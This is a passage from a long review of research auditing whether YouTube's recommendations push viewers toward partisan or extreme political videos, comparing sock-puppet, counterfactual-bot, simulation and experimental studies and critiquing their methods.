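The gap between the Left and the Right needs a separate explanation, because YouTube has no comparable rules against mainstream conservatives. Part of the gap may come from the labels. The Left group includes late-night talk shows, which is why many recommendations for Left accounts were in YouTube's entertainment and comedy categories. When an account watches one of these shows and then gets a homepage full of them, the recommendations may reflect the popularity of this kind of comedy as much as its politics.

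Popularity could also explain the recommendations that new accounts received. Only 3 per cent of these were news and politics. Of that 3 per cent, 51 per cent came from the Center, 42 per cent from the Left, 6 per cent from the Right, and 1 per cent or less from each of the other groups. Ibrahim and colleagues compared these shares with the number of videos in each group and found significantly more left-leaning recommendations than the video counts would predict. But although the Center had more videos than the Left, the Left had the most views of any group, so a recommender that favoured popular videos regardless of their politics would also recommend a lot of the Left. To show a political bias, the researchers would have needed to compare recommendations with views, which might have given quite a different result.

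The numbers are also small. If each of the 272 new accounts in this test received 20 recommendations, about 160 in total were political, including roughly 70 from the Left and 10 from the Right.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Haroon and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Puppets | 100,000 browsers, not logged in | 360 new Google accounts on phones |
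| Training | 100 videos of one kind, 30 seconds each | 30 videos of one kind, then usually 30 of another |
| Choice of next video | "Up next" recommendation, from a random seed | Top homepage recommendation |
| Measure of politics | Who tweets the video | The channel's label |
| Main outcomes | Match with training, slant, listed channels | Videos needed to change the homepage, movement between groups |
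| Emphasis | More partisan and problematic videos for the right | Stronger pull away from the right |

Some of these differences probably matter little. In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) found that recommendations did not differ significantly between logged-in accounts and browsers with cookies, or between puppets that watched all of a video and those that watched only part.

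The difference in how the two studies measure politics matters much more. A very-right puppet in the larger study had watched politicians, pundits and news outlets with a strongly conservative audience. In the other study, most of those videos would count as Right, and Far Right would mean channels like Richard Spencer's. The larger study found that YouTube gives very-right viewers plenty of what they like, and the other found that it moves accounts away from the Far Right, but these findings are largely about different videos. YouTube could easily do both by recommending Fox News often and white nationalists very rarely.

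Haroon and colleagues' list of channels also consists in large part of types that Ibrahim and colleagues call Anti-Woke, and those channels attracted more accounts in the third stage than the Right did. If many of the problematic recommendations were for channels like Joe Rogan's, the two results would be consistent.

The two studies also measured different outcomes. The larger one did not test how hard it is to leave a group, and the smaller one did not follow the sidebar. A homepage can match a person's history closely and still change as soon as that person watches something else. The first stage of the phone experiment supports the larger study's homepage results, since both found that YouTube quickly offers people more of the politics they have just watched.

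Neither study supports the idea that YouTube commonly leads people from mainstream to extreme politics. The larger one found a small increase in recommendations from a very broad list of channels, and the smaller one found almost no movement from Right to Far Right. Their evidence on bias towards the left or the right is weaker, because neither team had a convincing baseline. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, looked for a better comparison by training bots on real people's histories.

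The two studies' results still differ for people near the centre. Puppets with centrist training received first recommendations that leaned right more often than left, while the new phone accounts received seven times as many political videos from the Left as from the Right. This may be partly because the phone accounts had no viewing history and the tests took place at different times, but the way each study labelled videos may also account for much of it. Both teams have published their data, so someone could test this by scoring the phone videos by their Twitter audiences and labelling the browser videos by channel.

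## Bots compared with the viewers they copy (Hosseinmardi and others, 2024)

To measure how much YouTube's recommendations affect what someone watches, we need to know what they would have watched without them. Suppose a man watches ten far-right videos in a week, six of which YouTube recommended. Without the recommendations, he might have searched for the same six videos, or he might have watched football. Browsing records show only what he did watch. Bots with invented histories don't help either, because there is no real viewer to compare them with.

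In 2024, Hosseinmardi, Manoel Ribeiro and colleagues tried to make the missing comparison between viewers' own choices and YouTube's recommendations, using what they call counterfactual bots. Several bots copy one real person's viewing history. Then one bot keeps copying that person while the others watch only what YouTube recommends. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the person did, and the researchers concluded that recommendations play, "if anything, a moderating role".

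### From one history to four bots

The viewing histories came from a new Nielsen panel of 87,988 Americans, whose desktop browsing the company logged from October 2021 to December 2022. The researchers selected people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, took 120-video stretches from their records, and sorted them by the politics of the news in the first 60 videos. Of the 12,969 stretches with at least a minute of news, about two-thirds were almost entirely centrist. Only 144, from 90 people, were heavily far right.

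A random sample would have contained hardly any of the viewers that critics worry about, so the researchers deliberately chose far more of them. They used 125 stretches, of which 32 were centrist and 93 came from the far-right group. They divided the 93 by how much far-right content the person watched: 35 low, 41 medium and 17 high. For each stretch, the experiment went like this:

1. Four bots, each logged in to a Google account, watched the person's first 60 videos in the original order. They kept to half the person's viewing times and half the pauses between videos, up to a limit.
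2. One bot, the control, went on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three watched 60 videos that YouTube recommended. One always took the top video in the sidebar, another picked at random from the first 30 in the sidebar, and the last picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage.
4. The researchers compared the politics of what the control watched with the politics of what each of the others watched.

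Identical accounts don't get exactly the same recommendations, so the researchers planned to run everything three times. They ended up with 1,304 runs of 120 videos each.

Each video is given its channel's score on a left (negative) to right (positive) scale that draws on Reddit data. The average score is zero and the standard deviation is 0.08. Scores within 0.08 of zero count as centre, and scores above 0.16 count as far right. A "far right" channel is therefore well to the right of average, but not necessarily white nationalist. The scores agree only moderately with earlier lists of left- and right-wing channels (a rank correlation of 0.65).

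Here is an invented example of four videos after the shared history:

| Video | What the person watched | What the "up next" bot watched |
|---|---|---|
| 61st | Far-right talk show (0.20) | Another episode of it (0.20) |
| 62nd | Guitar lesson (0.00) | Conservative news clip (0.12) |
| 63rd | Far-right interview (0.24) | Football highlights (0.00) |
| 64th | Far-right talk show (0.20) | Film trailer (0.00) |
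| Average | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The researchers call the gap between the two averages the viewer's preference:

preference = control bot's score − recommendation-following bot's score

In the example, the gap is 0.08. A positive gap means that a right-wing viewer chose more partisan videos than YouTube alone would have supplied, and a negative gap would mean that the viewer chose less partisan ones.

### Results by type of viewer

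Centrist viewers and their matching bots, which followed recommendations, both watched videos that were close to neutral on average. In the preprint, Hosseinmardi and colleagues put the effect size of the difference between them below 0.2, which researchers usually regard as small.

For the far-right groups, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the person had. This gap widened with the amount of far-right content the person watched, and was widest for the 17 heaviest histories. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra far-right video among the first 60 adds about 0.003 to the gap for the two sidebar rules and 0.002 for the homepage rule. Thirty more far-right videos would therefore make the sidebar gap about 0.09 larger, slightly more than a standard deviation.

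The model also gives one overall figure for each rule: 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for a random sidebar video and 0.047 for a random homepage video. The researchers infer from these that the homepage is more moderate than the sidebar. But the figures are hard to interpret, because each is the predicted gap for someone who had watched no centre, right or far-right videos. The model's other terms are zero only for such a viewer. Hardly anyone in the experiment can have been like that, so the comparison between light and heavy viewers is better evidence.

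The gap between the bots and the viewers they copied stayed about the same over the 60 videos. A rabbit hole would also have made it shrink, because the recommended videos would have become as extreme as the viewers' own choices, or more extreme.

The result was similar for viewers of far-left channels. It was also similar when the bots that copied the 17 heaviest viewers subscribed to the three channels each person had visited most. Subscriptions matter because Chen and colleagues found that most viewing of extremist channels comes from people who subscribe to at least one. When the researchers scored videos by popularity instead of politics, they found no consistent difference between the people and the bots, so the moderating effect doesn't seem to come simply from a preference for popular videos.

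However, "less partisan" may often mean "less political". The scoring system covers about 7.5 million channels of every kind, so a bot's score falls whether it drifts from far-right talk shows to football or to network news. A drift away from politics would fit the German audit, in which chains of recommendations soon led to non-political videos. The lower scores still count against the rabbit hole claim, but they don't show that YouTube offers far-right viewers a more balanced account of politics.

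The team's earlier browsing study found that people who watched several far-right videos in a row later watched more of them. YouTube could have reacted to the run, or the person could have become more interested. The experiment also examined this question, because some of the copied histories happened to have such runs at the end of the first 60 videos. After runs of three or four far-right videos, the person then watched more partisan videos than the bots with the same history. After runs of two, the result was unclear for the top sidebar video. Amir Ghasemian, one of the researchers, wrote that the increase was "due to a change in user preferences toward more partisan videos", as Brown reported in Reason.

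That seems a fair reading of what happened after the run, but the change in preferences also needs an explanation. If watching four far-right videos made someone want a fifth, that is the effect critics feared, even if the viewer found the fifth without a recommendation. The experiment also doesn't show how the viewer found the first four.

### What the comparison leaves out

The experiment doesn't show what a person would have watched without recommendations, which the study's abstract defines as the missing counterfactual. On a web page that sets out the calculation, Hosseinmardi and colleagues subtract what a viewer would watch under the recommender's control from what the viewer actually watched. But the real viewer was also using YouTube with its recommendations, so the study compares a mixture of choice and recommendation with recommendation alone.

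A bot can watch less far-right content than the viewer it copies even when recommendations have increased that viewer's far-right viewing. Suppose a woman would watch 10 far-right videos out of 60 if YouTube recommended nothing. With recommendations, she discovers channels she likes and watches 30. A bot that copies her history and then picks suggestions at random watches 20. The experiment would correctly find that YouTube's suggestions are more moderate than her choices, even though recommendations had tripled her far-right viewing.

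The experiment can test Tufekci's version of the claim, in which YouTube keeps offering something stronger than what the viewer has just watched. If that were generally true, the bots that followed YouTube's suggestions should have ended up with more extreme videos than the people they copied, but they ended up with less extreme ones. The researchers classified people by their first 60 videos only, and people picked for an unusually far-right stretch will tend to be a little less far right in the next one. This makes the result more convincing, because the gap remained even though the selection method should have narrowed it.

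Comparison with the heaviest viewers is also an easy test for YouTube to pass, because a third of its suggestions could be far-right videos and still look moderate beside the habits of someone who watches such videos half the time. The centrists matter more for the claim that YouTube leads ordinary viewers to extreme content, but there were only 32 centrist histories. If YouTube led 3 per cent of such viewers to extreme channels, a sample of 32 would have a better than one-in-three chance of including none of them. An average can also hide movement in both directions, since a far-left video and a far-right one cancel out.

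### Where preferences come from

The gap described as a preference may partly reflect YouTube's earlier recommendations, because people in the panel had been using YouTube before Nielsen's records began, many of them probably for years. If a bot had copied Caleb Cain's history in 2016, the experiment would have treated his taste for far-right channels as his own, whatever part YouTube had played in it. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as a feedback loop, in which earlier recommendations shape the history that the system then responds to.

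An experiment on the social network X shows how such a loop can hide an effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to one of the site's two feeds for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts the person followed, newest first. In the other feed, an algorithm chose the posts, including some from accounts the person didn't follow. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations, but switching in the other direction had no comparable effect.

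The likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following those activists after it was switched off. A researcher who had only switched the algorithm off would have concluded that it had no influence. The counterfactual bots have a similar weakness, because they copy people whom YouTube's recommendations may already have influenced. Subscriptions on YouTube could preserve the effect of an early recommendation in the same way. However, X is a different site, and Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on party loyalty or on hostility between the parties.

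Bots also can't react to what they see. A real person might find one of 30 suggestions fascinating, watch it to the end and look for more, while the random bot is equally likely to pick any of them. Morosini and colleagues try to address this by using AI agents as the users. Each agent has a written description of a person's background and politics, reads each post, and decides whether to like it, follow its author, open the replies or move on. They ran 1,120 of these agents on X after the 2024 presidential election. The agents behave less mechanically, but their descriptions stay fixed throughout, so they can't be radicalised either.

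The study also has practical limitations. The histories come from desktop computers, and the bots watched in two or three days what could have taken a person months. The bots ran in early 2023, but the people they copied had watched up to 15 months earlier, in a period that included the 2022 midterm elections. If YouTube had less new political material to recommend in early 2023, that alone would have made the bots seem more moderate. The researchers say their findings apply only to the period after YouTube's 2019 changes, because nobody outside the company can recreate the earlier system.

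### How long YouTube remembers

In a second experiment, the team tested what happens when a far-right viewer loses interest. They used 44 of the medium and heavy far-right histories, and had some bots watch 30 videos from a history and others watch 120. The bots then switched to the history of a randomly chosen centrist. The team defined the forgetting time as the number of videos a bot watched after the switch before YouTube's recommendations matched those for a moderate viewer with no far-right past.

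The sidebar's average became neutral about 30 videos after the switch, whether the bot had watched 30 or 120 videos before it. Far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos. The homepage started out less partisan than the sidebar, and its average also became neutral after about 30 videos, but a few far-right suggestions still appeared there after 90. These faded more slowly for bots with the longer history. Hosseinmardi told Reissman and Gardiner, in the University of Pennsylvania article *The YouTube Algorithm Isn’t Radicalizing People*, that the homepage caters more to a person's preferences, while the sidebar has more to do with the current video.

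Thirty videos is far more than the one or two that Ibrahim and colleagues' accounts needed to escape Far Right recommendations. But Ibrahim and colleagues counted an account as having escaped once the new kind of video outnumbered the old kind on its homepage, which can happen long before far-right suggestions disappear.

How hard it is to watch 30 moderate videos in a row depends on the person. Someone who watches three videos a day would have to choose moderate ones for ten days while YouTube was still suggesting some far-right ones. The bots could do this reliably because they followed a script. The experiment also doesn't test what happens when a viewer goes back to far-right videos. If the sidebar mainly follows the current video, a single far-right video on the eleventh day might bring back many of the old suggestions.

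### The amplification paradox

Some audits find that following recommendations blindly leads to more extreme videos, yet records of real viewers suggest that recommendations aren't the main source of extreme viewing. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, used a simulation to show how both could be true. (The first of the three is the Ribeiro who led the study of commenters.)

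Their model has 600 imaginary users, ranging from far left to far right, and 600 items to watch: 75 far left, 125 left, 200 centre, 125 right and 75 far right. Each item has a utility for each user, a number for how much that user would like it. Far-right items have high utility for a few users and very little for everyone else. The recommender has no information about politics. It finds the ten users whose past choices most resemble the current user's and suggests 20 items based on what those ten consumed, a method called collaborative filtering.

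First, the researchers simulated users who picked suggestions at random, as a bot would. Wherever they started, these users saw more and more far-left and far-right items. For those who began with a far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13 per cent to about 17 per cent over 20 steps. Far-right items make up 12.5 per cent of the catalogue, so the share started near chance and rose somewhat above it.

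Then they simulated users who were more likely to pick what they liked. To judge whether the recommender amplified a topic for these users, they needed an estimate of what each user would choose without it:

expected share of a topic = utility of all items on that topic / utility of all items in the catalogue

If left-wing items provide a quarter of a user's total utility, they are expected to make up 25 per cent of what the user chooses. If they make up half, the recommender has amplified left-wing content. By this standard, the recommender never amplified far-left or far-right content. Centrists rarely saw extreme items and rarely chose them, and even users who started on the far right consumed no more far-right content than expected.

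The explanation is that most people ignore niche items when they have a choice, and the recommender learns from this. It doesn't depend on the content being extreme, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the same thing could happen with videos about Japanese carpentry. They compare the model to an existence proof because it shows that the two findings can both be true, but not that this explanation holds on YouTube. They also didn't test how the results change with other settings.

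The expected share is a generous baseline because it assumes that, without a recommender, people would choose from the whole catalogue as if they knew everything in it. On the real YouTube, they would have to rely on searches, links and friends, and might never find a small far-right channel. A recommender could therefore deamplify the far right by the model's standard and still introduce people to channels they would otherwise have missed. The model also fixes users' tastes from the start, so it can't show whether recommendations change them.

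The paradox is also smaller than it was in early 2023, because the simulation paper relied partly on a preprint by Haroon and colleagues, and the published version was much less alarming.

### Do recommendations change opinions?

The fourth part of the original claim was that viewers change as a result of what YouTube recommends. To test it, Naijia Liu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos, and controlled the recommendations themselves. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports four experiments with a total of 8,883 Americans:

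| Study | Subject | People recruited | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gun control | 2,583 | Slanted or balanced recommendations |
| 2 | Minimum wage | 2,442 | Slanted or balanced recommendations |
| 3 | Minimum wage | 2,826 | Slanted or balanced recommendations |
| 4 | Minimum wage | 1,032 | Fixed sequence of constant or rising extremity |

In the first three studies, people answered questions about the subject and came back a week later to watch up to five videos. After each video, the site offered four more. Three of the four took the same side as the video just watched if the recommendations were slanted, and two did if they were balanced. Liberals and conservatives began with a video from their own side, while moderates began with one from a randomly chosen side. Everyone answered the questions again right afterwards. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

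Compared with balanced recommendations, slanted ones lowered the share of liberal videos that conservatives chose by 12 percentage points and raised the share that liberals chose by 6 points. People also chose videos from their own side slightly more often than they would have by picking at random.

Slanted recommendations had much less effect on what viewers thought. The researchers measured opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Two of the twelve comparisons across the three studies showed a significant effect, both in Study 3. Conservatives became 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who started with a conservative video became 0.05 more conservative. On a question with five possible answers, one step is worth 0.25, so a shift of 0.05 is equivalent to one person in five moving one step on every question.

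Liu and colleagues call these effects small, and most of the others were indistinguishable from zero. Still, one person in five is quite a lot for 23 minutes of video, if the effect is real and lasts. The researchers asked for opinions only straight after the session, so they can't tell whether the effect would fade by the next morning and hardly matter, or build up over many evenings and become large.

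The starting video had a clearer effect on moderates. Those who began with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one. The researchers take this as evidence that their method could also have detected an effect of the recommendations. But the difference was detectable only among people with slanted recommendations, which kept offering more of the side they had started on, and not among those with balanced ones. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that watching a run of videos from one side shifts people's views a little and that recommendations can help to prolong the run.

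Study 4 tested rabbit holes directly. People watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage. Some series stayed at the same level of extremity and others became more extreme. The increase had no detectable effect on participants' opinions, although almost 90 per cent said they had learned something new. The researchers had to arrange the more extreme series themselves, because in the recommendations they had collected from YouTube, extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones, much as in the bot experiment.

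These studies are better at ruling out a large effect on most people than a severe effect on a few. The smallest average shift that the first three could reliably detect was 0.02 to 0.04. If one viewer in a hundred moved halfway along the scale, from the centre to one end, the average would change by only 0.005. The topics were also less extreme than the ones that worried Tufekci. Liu and colleagues avoided white nationalism and vaccine scepticism for ethical reasons, and most Americans have already heard many arguments about guns.

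People can be much easier to persuade when they know little about a subject. In *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, Epstein and Flores (2024) asked Americans who knew little about Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, the two main candidates in Australia's 2019 election, to choose between them. Participants spent 10 to 15 minutes on a YouTube simulator with 40 videos. The videos at the top of the list and in the "up next" position favoured Morrison for some participants and Shorten for others.

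In the first experiment, with 959 people, the number who preferred the favoured candidate rose by 51.5 per cent. In an evenly divided group, that would raise the candidate's share of the vote from 50 to about 76 per cent. In the second experiment, with 491 people, the researchers put two videos for the other candidate near the top so that the bias was less obvious, and the number rose by 65.6 per cent.

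These lists were far more one-sided than three recommendations out of four, and no one in the study had a stake in who governed Australia. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether YouTube could change someone's mind about gun control. They are more relevant to people who use YouTube to learn about something new, such as the Germans who searched for news about Chemnitz in 2018.

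## How account history, starting video and depth change a result

Some of the disagreement between audits may come from how researchers set up their puppets. They choose what a puppet watches first, which video it starts from, whether it logs in and how many recommendations it follows. Chandio and colleagues tested each of these choices by changing it while keeping the others fixed.

### Recommendation trees

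Every puppet began with a training set of 32 videos. The researchers picked the niche set from little-watched videos in Reddit communities devoted to fringe ideas, such as the belief that the earth is flat. They chose the mainstream set by searching YouTube for the same subjects, with phrases such as "flat earth debunked", and taking the most popular results. The niche videos averaged 25,000 views and the mainstream ones 5.9 million.

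The puppet then opened one of two seed videos, a niche one with 7,100 views or a mainstream one with 3.8 million. Neither video covered a subject in the training sets. YouTube offered at least 40 recommendations beside each video, and each of those led to a page with 40 more. The researchers call this branching a recommendation tree.

Ten steps with 40 recommendations at each make about ten million billion paths, too many to explore. Each path also needs its own puppet, because the videos a puppet watches on one path would affect what it is recommended on the next. Chandio and colleagues explored five paths, using one puppet for each. One puppet always took the first recommendation, another always took the last, and three took positions chosen in advance, with a preference for those near the top. The researchers recorded every recommendation along the way, including the ones the puppets didn't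 follow.

At each point they measured the recommended videos' average views, the variety of channels, and how similar the titles and descriptions were. They ran the crawls they compared from the same place at the same time, and matching puppets reached each point within seconds of each other.

Even identical puppets get somewhat different recommendations, so the researchers estimated the effect of a setting by taking the typical difference between trees with different settings and subtracting the typical difference between trees with the same settings. For example, if trees with different settings typically differ by 3 million views at matching points and trees with the same settings differ by 1 million, the effect of the setting is 2 million views. The researchers resampled their data a million times to calculate a 95 per cent interval for each effect.

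### One video against thirty-two

Changing the seed generally affected popularity more than changing the whole training set:

| What changed (mainstream to niche) | What stayed the same | Average views, millions | Effect, millions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | Mainstream seed | 7.15 to 4.94 | 0.84 | 0.34 to 1.33 |
| Training set | Niche seed | 4.32 to 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.46 to 2.19 |
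| Seed video | Mainstream training | 10.71 to 7.78 | 1.51 | 0.73 to 2.31 |
| Seed video | Niche training | 4.93 to 1.72 | 2.87 | 2.68 to 3.05 |

The effects are smaller than the differences between the averages because they exclude the variation between identical puppets. The seed's advantage is also less consistent than its largest effect implies, since its smaller effect, 1.51 million, is below the training set's larger one, 1.82 million, and their intervals overlap. Still, it is striking that one seed video could have an effect comparable to that of 32 training videos.

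Chandio and colleagues attribute this to a recency bias, meaning that YouTube gives the latest video much more weight than earlier ones. The seed also influences recommendations indirectly, because it affects which videos the puppet watches next, and those become its most recent history. Brown and colleagues likewise found that the last two videos had the most influence on what YouTube offered their volunteers.

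The subjects of the recommendations also differed by seed. The mainstream seed led puppets to celebrity scandals, health and medicine. The niche seed led them mostly to news, with Fox News the largest contributor, and to political talk involving figures as different as Jordan Peterson and Noam Chomsky. The mainstream seed occasionally led to Peterson or Fox News too, but the niche seed led to none of the mainstream seed's main subjects.

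Audits that match the starting video to the puppet's history can be hard to interpret. If a puppet trained on conservative videos starts from a conservative video and gets conservative recommendations, the last video it watched might have produced them on its own. The preprint by Haroon and colleagues also showed the effect of the starting video, since most of the difference between their right-wing and centrist puppets disappeared when both started from a centrist video.

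However, Chandio and colleagues used only one seed video of each kind. The two videos differed in subject as well as popularity, and an obscure guitar lesson might have led to quite different videos than an obscure fringe video did. Running more trees from the same two seeds would narrow the intervals, but it wouldn't show whether other seeds give similar results.

The averages in the table also show how unstable these measurements are. Mainstream training with a mainstream seed averaged 7.15 million views in one set of four trees and 10.71 million in another. The settings were the same, yet the gap is larger than any of the four effects. Mainstream training with the niche seed showed a similar jump, from 4.32 to 7.78 million, which suggests that something about the timing of those crawls raised both numbers. Comparing crawls made at the same time removes most of this problem, but it remains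 when comparing audits that two teams ran months apart.

### Logging in and having a history

The researchers tested accounts and viewing time with mainstream training and the mainstream seed:

| Comparison | Average views, millions | Effect, millions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged in, or cookies only | 9.20 and 7.72 | 0.05 | −0.90 to 0.99 |
| History cleared, or kept | 12.34 and 8.47 | 2.65 | 1.82 to 3.46 |
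| Watching 100% or 50% of each video | 7.69 and 7.84 | −0.29 | −0.86 to 0.28 |
| Watching 50% or 25% | 12.13 and 9.55 | −1.03 | −3.52 to 1.53 |
| Watching 25% or 10% | 14.11 and 13.59 | −0.85 | −2.10 to 0.43 |

A negative effect means that trees with the same settings differed from each other more than they differed from trees with the other setting.

Chandio and colleagues detected no difference in the popularity, variety of channels or subject of videos recommended to puppets logged in to new accounts and puppets that only kept YouTube's cookies. They conclude that a browser with cookies is "as good as a YouTube account" for an audit, which would save the $8 a month they paid for each account. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion, because the interval for popularity includes effects of almost a million views in either direction. They could therefore have missed a difference as large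 as the 0.84 million views that resulted from changing the entire training set with the same seed.

Clearing the training videos from a puppet's history changed its recommendations substantially. YouTube offered puppets with cleared histories videos with 12.34 million views on average, compared with 8.47 million for those that kept their history, and the subjects of the videos also changed. YouTube apparently recommends very popular videos when it has little information about a viewer. Ribeiro had suspected this when he saw how often YouTube sent anonymous crawlers to CNN and Fox News.

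The researchers suggest that auditors could clear an account and reuse it for another puppet. Clearing removed much of the training, but the researchers didn't compare cleared accounts with new ones that had no watch history, so they can't tell whether any of the training remained. They also say they didn't check whether Google keeps other data.

These results help with the 2019 argument over logged-out data, in which both sides tended to treat logging in and having a history as the same thing. A puppet can have either without the other:

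| | No viewing history | A viewing history |
|---|---|---|
| Not logged in | Ledwich and Zaitsev's program | Haroon and colleagues' browsers |
| Logged in | Ibrahim and colleagues' new accounts before training | Brown and colleagues' volunteers |

Haroon and colleagues' audit used browsers that weren't logged in, but they kept their cookies and received recommendations that matched their training, so the lack of a login is a fairly weak objection. The lack of a watch history is a much stronger objection to Ledwich and Zaitsev's crawl. If YouTube offers more popular videos to viewers without a history, the crawl will probably make the site look more favourable to mainstream channels than it is for regular viewers.

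A new account is also a poor substitute for one that someone has used for ten years. The older account may have hundreds of subscriptions, thousands of searches and a record of what its owner watched on a phone and a television. Chandio and colleagues tested whether logging in matters when the history is the same, but real accounts rarely have the same history as a sock puppet.

Watching less of each video, down to 10 per cent, made no detectable difference either. The researchers compared neighbouring levels but not 10 per cent with 100, so several small differences could add up. They suspect that YouTube counts a video as watched after about 30 seconds, which even 10 per cent of a long video would exceed. If so, Haroon and colleagues may have played their training videos for long enough, at 30 seconds each, though the researchers in this study did not test a fixed 30 seconds.

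Chandio and colleagues also try to explain why Haroon's and Ibrahim's teams disagreed about political bias, though they accidentally swap the two conclusions, calling Ibrahim's result right-leaning and Haroon's left-leaning. They suggest differences in accounts, viewing time and starting videos. But their own tests found no detectable effect of accounts or viewing time, so of the three, only the starting video has much support. The different ways of labelling videos still seem at least as important.

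### What happens after ten steps

Depth, meaning the number of recommendations a puppet had followed, had the largest effect. Across all the crawls, videos recommended at the first step averaged 13.73 million views, and those at the tenth averaged 5.97 million. The effect of depth was 5.86 million views, twice that of any change of seed.

The recommendations also came from fewer channels. Chandio and colleagues measured variety with entropy, which is high when recommendations are spread evenly over many channels and low when a few dominate:

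entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of recommendations that come from channel *i*. If *k* channels have equal shares, the entropy is log₂ *k*, so raising 2 to the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally common channels. The average entropy fell from 4.59 bits at the first step to 3.12 at the tenth, or from roughly 24 equally common channels to nine.

The puppet moves from famous videos to more obscure ones from a small group of channels. This narrowing resembles a rabbit hole but could happen with any subject, because each new video gives YouTube another example of what to recommend. Most of these crawls had a mainstream training set and seed, and their recommendations included celebrity trials and medical advice.

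An auditor could mistake a general shift towards small channels for a preference for extremist ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2 per cent of recommendations for small channels lead to a channel on the auditor's list of extremists, and that no large channel is on the list. If small channels receive 20 per cent of all recommendations at the first step and 50 per cent at the tenth, the listed channels' share rises from 0.4 per cent to 1 per cent. The auditor could truthfully report that recommendations of extremist channels had risen by 150 per cent, even though recommendations of other small channels had risen by the same proportion.

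A person following that path would still see more extremist videos, but the increase alone wouldn't show that YouTube's recommendations had adapted to favour extremism. To test that, the auditor could start puppet accounts with different histories from the same seed video and compare their recommendations at the same step. If 3 per cent of recommendations are extremist for accounts with a far-right history and 1 per cent are for the others, depth can't explain the difference.

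This problem could explain part of the rise in recommendations for listed channels along Haroon and colleagues' trails. It is much less likely to explain the gap between their very-right and centrist puppets, since both groups followed trails of the same length.

Videos became much more popular as bots followed recommendations in Heuer and colleagues' German study, but less popular in Chandio and colleagues' American one. Both results could come from a gradual pull towards a typical level of popularity, and a similar pull might explain the drift to the right among Brown and colleagues' volunteers. The German bots started from obscure search results and would have moved up, while most of Chandio and colleagues' puppets started from a video with 3.8 million views and would have moved down. The two studies' view counts aren't directly comparable. The German study used medians for the videos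 its bots watched, while the American study used averages for all recommended videos, which a few enormous hits can raise a lot. Chandio and colleagues could check for a pull towards typical popularity by showing the effect of depth separately for each starting video.

None of their three measures captures extremism. View counts don't show whether a video is a Fox News clip or a knitting tutorial, and a narrow selection of channels could all be about chess. They also collected only four trees for most settings, so the study gives stronger evidence that some choices can matter than that the others don't. Its most useful advice to auditors is to publish the training set, the seed and the depth along with the result, since changing any of them could change the result.

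### Reading the news elsewhere

YouTube may also have information about a viewer that no puppet's viewing history contains. Google collects data from many other websites that use its services, such as Google Analytics, and its privacy policy allows it to personalise recommendations with that data. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) sets out a way to test whether reading news on other websites affects YouTube's recommendations.

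In their design, each puppet first watches a sports video, because they found that YouTube now leaves a fresh browser's homepage empty until it has played a video. The puppet then visits 20 news articles a day for five days and returns to YouTube's homepage after each batch. Four groups each visit articles from one type of outlet (extreme-left, left, right or extreme-right), a fifth visits articles that the fact-checking site PolitiFact has tagged as misinformation, and a control group visits none. Half of the test runs in Chrome, which lets Google track the puppet from site to site, and half in Brave, which blocks this tracking.

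The paper, published in March 2026, mostly describes a study design. It reports one preliminary result, from 100 puppets, about misinformation. After the puppets had read articles in Chrome, the titles and transcripts of their recommended videos were slightly more similar to false claims that PolitiFact had checked. The increase was 0.0134 on a measure with a maximum of 1, and it did not occur in Brave.

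Chouaki and colleagues don't report a margin of error for this figure or the result for the control group. Videos that debunk a claim and ordinary news reports on the same subject can also closely resemble the claim. The result is therefore only weak evidence that reading habits may influence YouTube's recommendations, and it provides no evidence about extreme politics. The researchers leave the political comparison and a test with logged-in accounts to future work.

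If browsing outside YouTube does affect its political recommendations, browsing records would be harder to interpret. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that viewers of far-right videos often read far-right websites, which suggests that they wanted such content before YouTube recommended it. But YouTube might also use that reading to decide what to recommend to them. An automated test account that never leaves YouTube couldn't detect this.

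### What outsiders can collect now

Repeating the older audits has become harder. YouTube's Data API, which lets programs request information about videos, could list the videos related to any given one until Google removed the feature on 7 August 2023. These lists were only a rough guide to what viewers saw. Researchers now have to collect recommendations from YouTube's pages, with puppets or with the help of volunteers.

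The API still offers a search function, which researchers often use to find videos about a subject. *Forgetful by Design?* (Rieder, Padilla and Coromina, 2025) tested it with eleven queries, repeated weekly for six months in 2024. For "Ukraine war", the search returned about 450 videos for each of the most recent 20 days, about 130 for each of the 40 days before that, and 20 or fewer for earlier days. Most or all of the missing videos were still on YouTube.

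They then searched for videos about the European Parliament election published in the month before voting ended. The day after the vote, they found 2,105. Ten weeks later, the same search found 500. Only five of the ten most-viewed videos from the first search still appeared in the later searches. A search for "mukbang", videos in which people eat large meals on camera, found 2,407 videos the first time. A week later, the same search found only 775 of those, along with 1,510 others from the same period.

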